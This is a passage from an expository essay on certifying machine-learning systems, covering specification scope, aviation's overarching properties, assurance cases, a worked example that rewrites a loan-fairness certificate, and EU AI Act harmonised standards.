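Having an outsider write the specification is also untested, at least in controlled experiments. Industries more often separate the builder from the assessor. European railways, for example, require an independent assessment of a system's safety case before approval (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*). An outside author may not be enough if the builder can still choose among specifications, as Microsoft could with the NSA's profiles for Windows 2000, so the outsider should also decide which specification applies.

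A true certificate can mislead if it omits any part of its scope. The paint detector's certificate omitted the population, and Apple's early privacy budget seemed small only if one ignored that it renewed every day. In *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022) recommend that engineers start from the requirements on the whole system and its operating conditions. Engineers then derive requirements for the model and its data, with numerical tolerances, and check that these cover every system requirement assigned to the model. This advice comes from an industrial research programme. The best experimental evidence for stating the scope comes from the survey in which a table of who could see people's data corrected many readers' beliefs.

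### Testing the specification and stating its limits

Checking a specification against bad systems is the best-tested step. Software researchers tested specifications on known wrong outputs and found that many were too weak, even among those for verified programs. For fairness and privacy, the evidence is mostly individual counterexamples.

Pairing properties is already common in robustness research, where certified accuracy excludes a classifier that always gives the same answer. *AutoSpec* shows why specifications themselves need a similar safeguard. Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AutoSpec*, generate specifications for neural networks from labelled data. Each specification covers a box of inputs and gives a range in which the output should fall. They define its accuracy as

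1 − Pr[the input is in the box and the correct output is outside the range].

With 50,000 examples, a measured accuracy of 97% is supposed to guarantee a true accuracy of at least 96.45%, with 95% confidence. But a specification can have high accuracy while covering few inputs. If its box contains 1% of inputs and its range is wrong for all of them, its accuracy is still 99%, because inputs outside the box count as correct.

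Jin and colleagues therefore add two measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of covered examples whose correct output is in the range, which would be zero in this case. Recall falls as more examples lie outside every box. They also warn against ranges so wide that they permit almost any output. In tests on four applications, a score combining precision and recall was up to 53% higher for the generated specifications than for hand-written ones.

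The accuracy guarantee also assumes that nobody used the examples to choose the specification, but *AutoSpec* uses the same examples to generate and certify specifications. A specification learned from a bank's past decisions would reproduce any discrimination in those decisions, however high its score.

*Yes we care!* (Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues, 2022) proposes certificates modelled on the care labels in clothes. One part of the label gives a method's theoretical properties. The other reports tests of a particular implementation on particular hardware, including whether it behaves as the theory predicts. A label could warn a non-expert that a fast algorithm often over- or underestimates the probabilities that a slower one calculates exactly. Morik and colleagues tried the labels on one family of statistical models. Nobody has yet tested whether readers of a fairness or robustness certificate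 would notice a list of exclusions.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Aviation regulators have a framework that treats the choice of specification as something to justify. In December 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) held a workshop that led to three "overarching properties". The aim was a short set of properties sufficient for approving any system, software or electronic hardware on an aircraft. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains them:

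- **Intent:** the "defined intended behavior" is a correct and complete record of the "desired behavior".
- **Correctness:** the implementation is correct with respect to the defined intended behavior, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the defined intended behavior does not require has no unacceptable impact on safety.

The desired behavior consists of the needs and constraints that stakeholders express, including those from regulations and the safety assessment. It corresponds to the requirement, and the defined intended behavior corresponds to the specification. In the set notation used earlier, correctness means b ∈ S, and a specification is complete if S ⊆ R.

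Intent therefore addresses narrow definitions directly. Holloway points out that a product with errors in its requirements may have correctness but not intent. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label has correctness but not intent if its specification requires only that the answer never change. A property derived from the implementation makes correctness easy to show, but under this framework the developer would still need separate evidence of intent.

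The framework is weaker on where the desired behavior comes from. A developer has to state the assumption that stakeholders know enough to express what they want, but doesn't have to justify it. Holloway defines stakeholders as people with both an interest in the product and the authority to influence its design. Loan applicants would not qualify because they lack that authority, so only regulators might represent them. As Holloway acknowledges, the claim that the three properties are sufficient for approval is also an assumption.

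Delseny and colleagues, whose working group included engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railway company SNCF, consider the properties "too abstract" to be a complete and usable way of showing compliance. An engineer who must show that a specification is complete still needs to know what evidence to provide. The FAA's working group had the same problem. It spent much of 2017 and 2018 developing criteria for judging whether a product has the properties, but case studies exposed deficiencies in the criteria, and the group then turned to explicit arguments.

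Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, reply that the properties are deliberately abstract so that they can apply to new technology, and list case studies in which engineers have used them. In one, a neural network monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's backup power supply. The analysts established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because they could not show that the data were representative. Daw and Holloway count this as a success because the framework identified the gap. That is fair, but the framework did not provide a way to close the gap, so the example also supports the critics.

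### Assurance cases and selective evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument that leads from evidence to a broad claim, such as "this system is safe enough to use on this aircraft". Its author divides the claim into narrower ones until there is evidence for each. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) is a guide to arguments about the three properties. Narrow certificates can serve as evidence in an assurance case. For example, a certified radius supports the claim that camera noise will not change a classifier's answer, if other evidence shows that the noise stays within the radius.

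*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA-sponsored report, builds arguments of this kind for a hypothetical system that uses cameras and neural networks to keep an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. A network may produce a wrong output for an ordinary image unlike those it was trained on, and no requirement on the network alone can reliably prevent this. The design therefore has three perception units, and the flight management system must announce a failure if all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles. The safety claim rightly depends on the whole system. But if all three networks made the same mistake, their outputs would agree and this check would miss it, so the argument also needs evidence that their errors are sufficiently independent.

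Paul and colleagues keep the data for developing the network separate from the data for qualifying it. They also want customers, engineers, safety specialists and regulators to agree on the foreseeable operating conditions. They say that hard questions must still be answered before anyone can rigorously validate how effective the arguments are.

The author of an assurance case can mislead by choosing which evidence to include. A case for the malware detector described earlier could contain only true statements, citing its clean training data and leaving out its recall of zero under attack. A lender could test its model in 20 cities, find large racial gaps in ten, and describe only five of the others. Readers could check every step of either argument without learning about the failures.

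One safeguard is to register the tests in advance and report all the results. Another is to have someone look for reasons why the claim might be false. Paul and colleagues report that Späth and colleagues did this for three machine-learning systems by adding "defeaters", specific doubts that would undermine the argument. An independent assessor can also help, but only if the assessor sees the evidence that the developer left out.

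### A loan model certified as "fair"

Suppose a lender's model has the certificate "Fair: race is not an input". An inspector has confirmed this by reading the list of inputs.

To rewrite the certificate, a regulator and representatives of applicants first agree on the requirement, without examining the model. They agree that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever their race, and that the lender should still be able to distinguish good risks from bad ones. Others might choose equal approval rates for all racial groups instead, but a useful model generally cannot meet both requirements when repayment rates differ between groups.

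An outside specialist then writes the specification. It divides applicants into four subgroups by sex and by whether they belong to the majority race or a minority race. Among applicants who would repay, the approval rates of any two subgroups may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The same limit applies among applicants who would not repay. The specialist keeps the ban on using race as an input because the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits racial discrimination in lending.

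Next comes the scope.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | The whole process, from identity check to loan decision |
| Population | Everyone who applies to this lender for a personal loan |
| Unit | One applicant, regardless of the number of applications |
| Parameters | Gaps of at most 10 points, with 95% confidence |
| Attacker | A lender that tries to tune its model to the audit |
| Period | Twelve months, or until the lender changes the process |

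The target is the whole process because, as Ramadan and colleagues describe, one program can pass information about a protected trait to another. A bank may use one program to check identity and assess the risk of money laundering, and another to set credit limits. The first program may lawfully use nationality. If it passes its risk score to the second, nationality can affect the credit decision even though it is not one of the second program's inputs. The assessor draws the audit sample only after the lender has fixed the model, so that the attacker cannot tailor the model to the sample.

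The specialist now tests the draft on five imagined systems, none of which takes race as an input. Assume the minority makes up 20% of applicants, each group is half men and half women, and the same share of each subgroup would repay.

- The constant refuser rejects everyone.
- The random approver accepts half of all applicants by lottery.
- The proxy user accepts people who have a good credit record and live in the north of the town. Nine-tenths of the majority live there, but only one-tenth of the minority. In both groups, 90% of people who would repay and 10% of those who would not have a good record, wherever they live.
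- The subgroup discriminator accepts 10% of the people in each subgroup who would not repay. Of those who would, it accepts 80% of majority men, 70% of majority women, 55% of minority men and 95% of minority women. The rate is 75% for each race and 75% for each sex.
- The sound system accepts about 80% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would not, with small differences between subgroups.

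The refuser and the random approver pass the draft because they treat all subgroups equally badly. The specialist therefore adds a usefulness condition, which requires the lender to approve at least 60% of applicants who would repay and at most 20% of those who would not.

| System | Would repay, approved | Would not repay, approved | Largest gap between subgroups | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
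| Constant refuser | 0% | 0% | 0 points | Pass | Fail |
| Random approver | 50% | 50% | 0 points | Pass | Fail |
| Proxy user | 67% | 7% | 72 points | Pass | Fail |
| Subgroup discriminator | 75% | 10% | 40 points | Pass | Fail |
| Sound system | 80% | 10% | 3 points | Pass | Pass |

The old specification accepts all five systems. In the new specification, the usefulness condition excludes the first two and the limit on gaps excludes the next two. The system that uses a proxy would have passed a test of usefulness alone, because its errors fall mainly on a small group.

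This trial is weaker evidence than it looks, because the specialist wrote the conditions with these five systems in mind. Somebody else should supply more. It is not hard to think of one: a lender that approves applicants fairly but charges minority borrowers more interest would pass the new text. The specialist can add a condition on interest rates or print the omission. If the specialist prints it, the certificate might read:

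> This lender's process for deciding personal loans does not use race as an input. Approval rates for majority men, majority women, minority men and minority women differ by at most 10 percentage points among applicants who would repay, and by at most 10 points among those who would not. The lender approves at least 60% of applicants who would repay and at most 20% of those who would not. Based on a random sample, these limits hold with 95% confidence. They apply for twelve months or until the process changes. This certificate does not cover interest rates, loan sizes, age, disability, or people who never applied.

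The word "fair" has gone, because the certificate still covers only part of what people mean by it.

### What the broader certificate costs

An inspector could check the old certificate in minutes. The new one requires eight approval rates: for each of the four subgroups, one rate for people who would repay and one for people who would not. Suppose the assessor wants measured gaps to be accurate to within 5 percentage points, so that a measured gap of 3 points guarantees a true gap below 10. Each rate then needs a margin of 2.5 points. By Hoeffding's inequality, for 95% confidence in all eight rates at once, the number of applicants behind each rate has to be

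n = ln(16/0.05) / (2 × 0.025²) ≈ 4,600,

or about 37,000 in total. The less conservative normal approximation reduces the total to about 13,000.

Finding out who would repay is even more expensive, because a lender normally learns this only about people to whom it lends. Half the sample must be people who would not repay, so a direct test would require about 18,000 bad loans, or 6,500 under the normal approximation. Few lenders would agree to this. The assessor could instead look at how rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but those who found another loan may not be typical of the rejected group. Or the specialist could drop the condition on people who would not repay and list it among the exclusions. The assessor also needs to know applicants' race. Ramadan and colleagues note that European law requires audits of high-risk systems for discrimination, while data-protection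 law severely restricts collecting sensitive data.

Breadth also gives assessors more discretion, so two experts may disagree about a broad claim without either being mistaken. Nothing in the requirement determines the limit of 10 points or the choice of four subgroups, and another specialist might reasonably choose differently. Assessors have even more discretion when the certified claim is that a system works under all "foreseeable operating conditions". Holloway warns against ignoring every improbable situation and against demanding that developers consider everything imaginable, and relies on "established practices and common sense" to find the balance. Aviation has had decades to develop such practices. Even in railways, which have detailed standards, the certification authority relies on the opinion of an independent expert, according to Delseny and colleagues.

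### Languages for specifying whole systems

Formal verification also requires expressing the broad property in a language that a verifier accepts, which can be difficult. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) examines VNN-LIB, the standard format for specifying properties of neural networks. A VNN-LIB specification can refer to only one network at a time, so it cannot express a property that relates the three networks of the runway system. The format is also verbose, and a definition of robustness that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines for a small image.

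Cordeiro and colleagues describe an "embedding gap" between the property people care about and the one the verifier checks. People think about concepts such as stopping distance or employment status, which a network receives as a list of numbers. If a program represents "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, a verifier will often check every value in between, because this is faster than checking the two separately. It may then reject a network because of its output for 0.97, an input that has no meaning.

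A proof about a whole program can have three parts. In the first, the verifier proves that the network has some property. The second shows that any network with this property behaves correctly once the program has translated its inputs and outputs. The third shows that the rest of the program works as required with a component that behaves this way. Many existing certificates are weak because they include only the first part.

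Two newer languages make broader specifications easier to write. *Vehicle* lets an author state a property in terms of the original problem, translates it into questions for a verifier, and can pass the result to a proof about the larger program. *CAISAR* can handle several networks in one specification. Neither has all five features that Cordeiro and colleagues want, which include precise mathematical meaning and proofs that another program can check. These languages also do not help the specialist choose which property to specify.

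### Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, a definition in a technical standard can acquire legal force. Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set general requirements for high-risk systems, on subjects such as data, accuracy and robustness. The European Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the details. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each published standard and, if the standard accurately reflects the law, submits a reference to it for the Official Journal. This creates a presumption of conformity. Under Article 40, as the Commission's request for standards summarises it, the law presumes that a system which conforms to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

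The presumption can be rebutted, but the burden of proof is on whoever doubts that the system complies. If a standard defined non-discrimination as leaving race out of the inputs, a lender whose model redlines could meet the standard and benefit from the presumption. The Commission's review should catch a definition that crude, but it might more easily miss a weak threshold or an incomplete list of subgroups.

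So far, the standards have not settled such questions. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written to support the Act, a quality management standard. Digital Policy Alert records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. The standard sets out how a provider should organise its work, but a provider with a well-organised process can still check a badly chosen property.

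Standards closer to the properties themselves are still drafts. CEN and CENELEC sent *AI Risk Management* (2026) to their members for comment in May. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page, a cybersecurity standard is at the same stage, with publication planned for January 2027. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité also lists a "trustworthiness framework" among the standards in development.

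The work is well behind schedule. The Commission moved the original deadline from April 2025 to August 2026, according to the Council of the EU. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council (2026) amended the Act, citing delays in preparing standards. The duties for one large class of high-risk systems, including credit scoring, now begin on 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

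CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional, temporary measure to help the bodies catch up. They can skip the final vote on a standard if the consultation goes well, and would then address any comments in the next version. The risk is that an objection that a definition is too narrow could arrive in time and still have to wait for that version, while systems that meet the definition benefit from the presumption of conformity. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission in November 2026 for more transparency in how the standards are developed.
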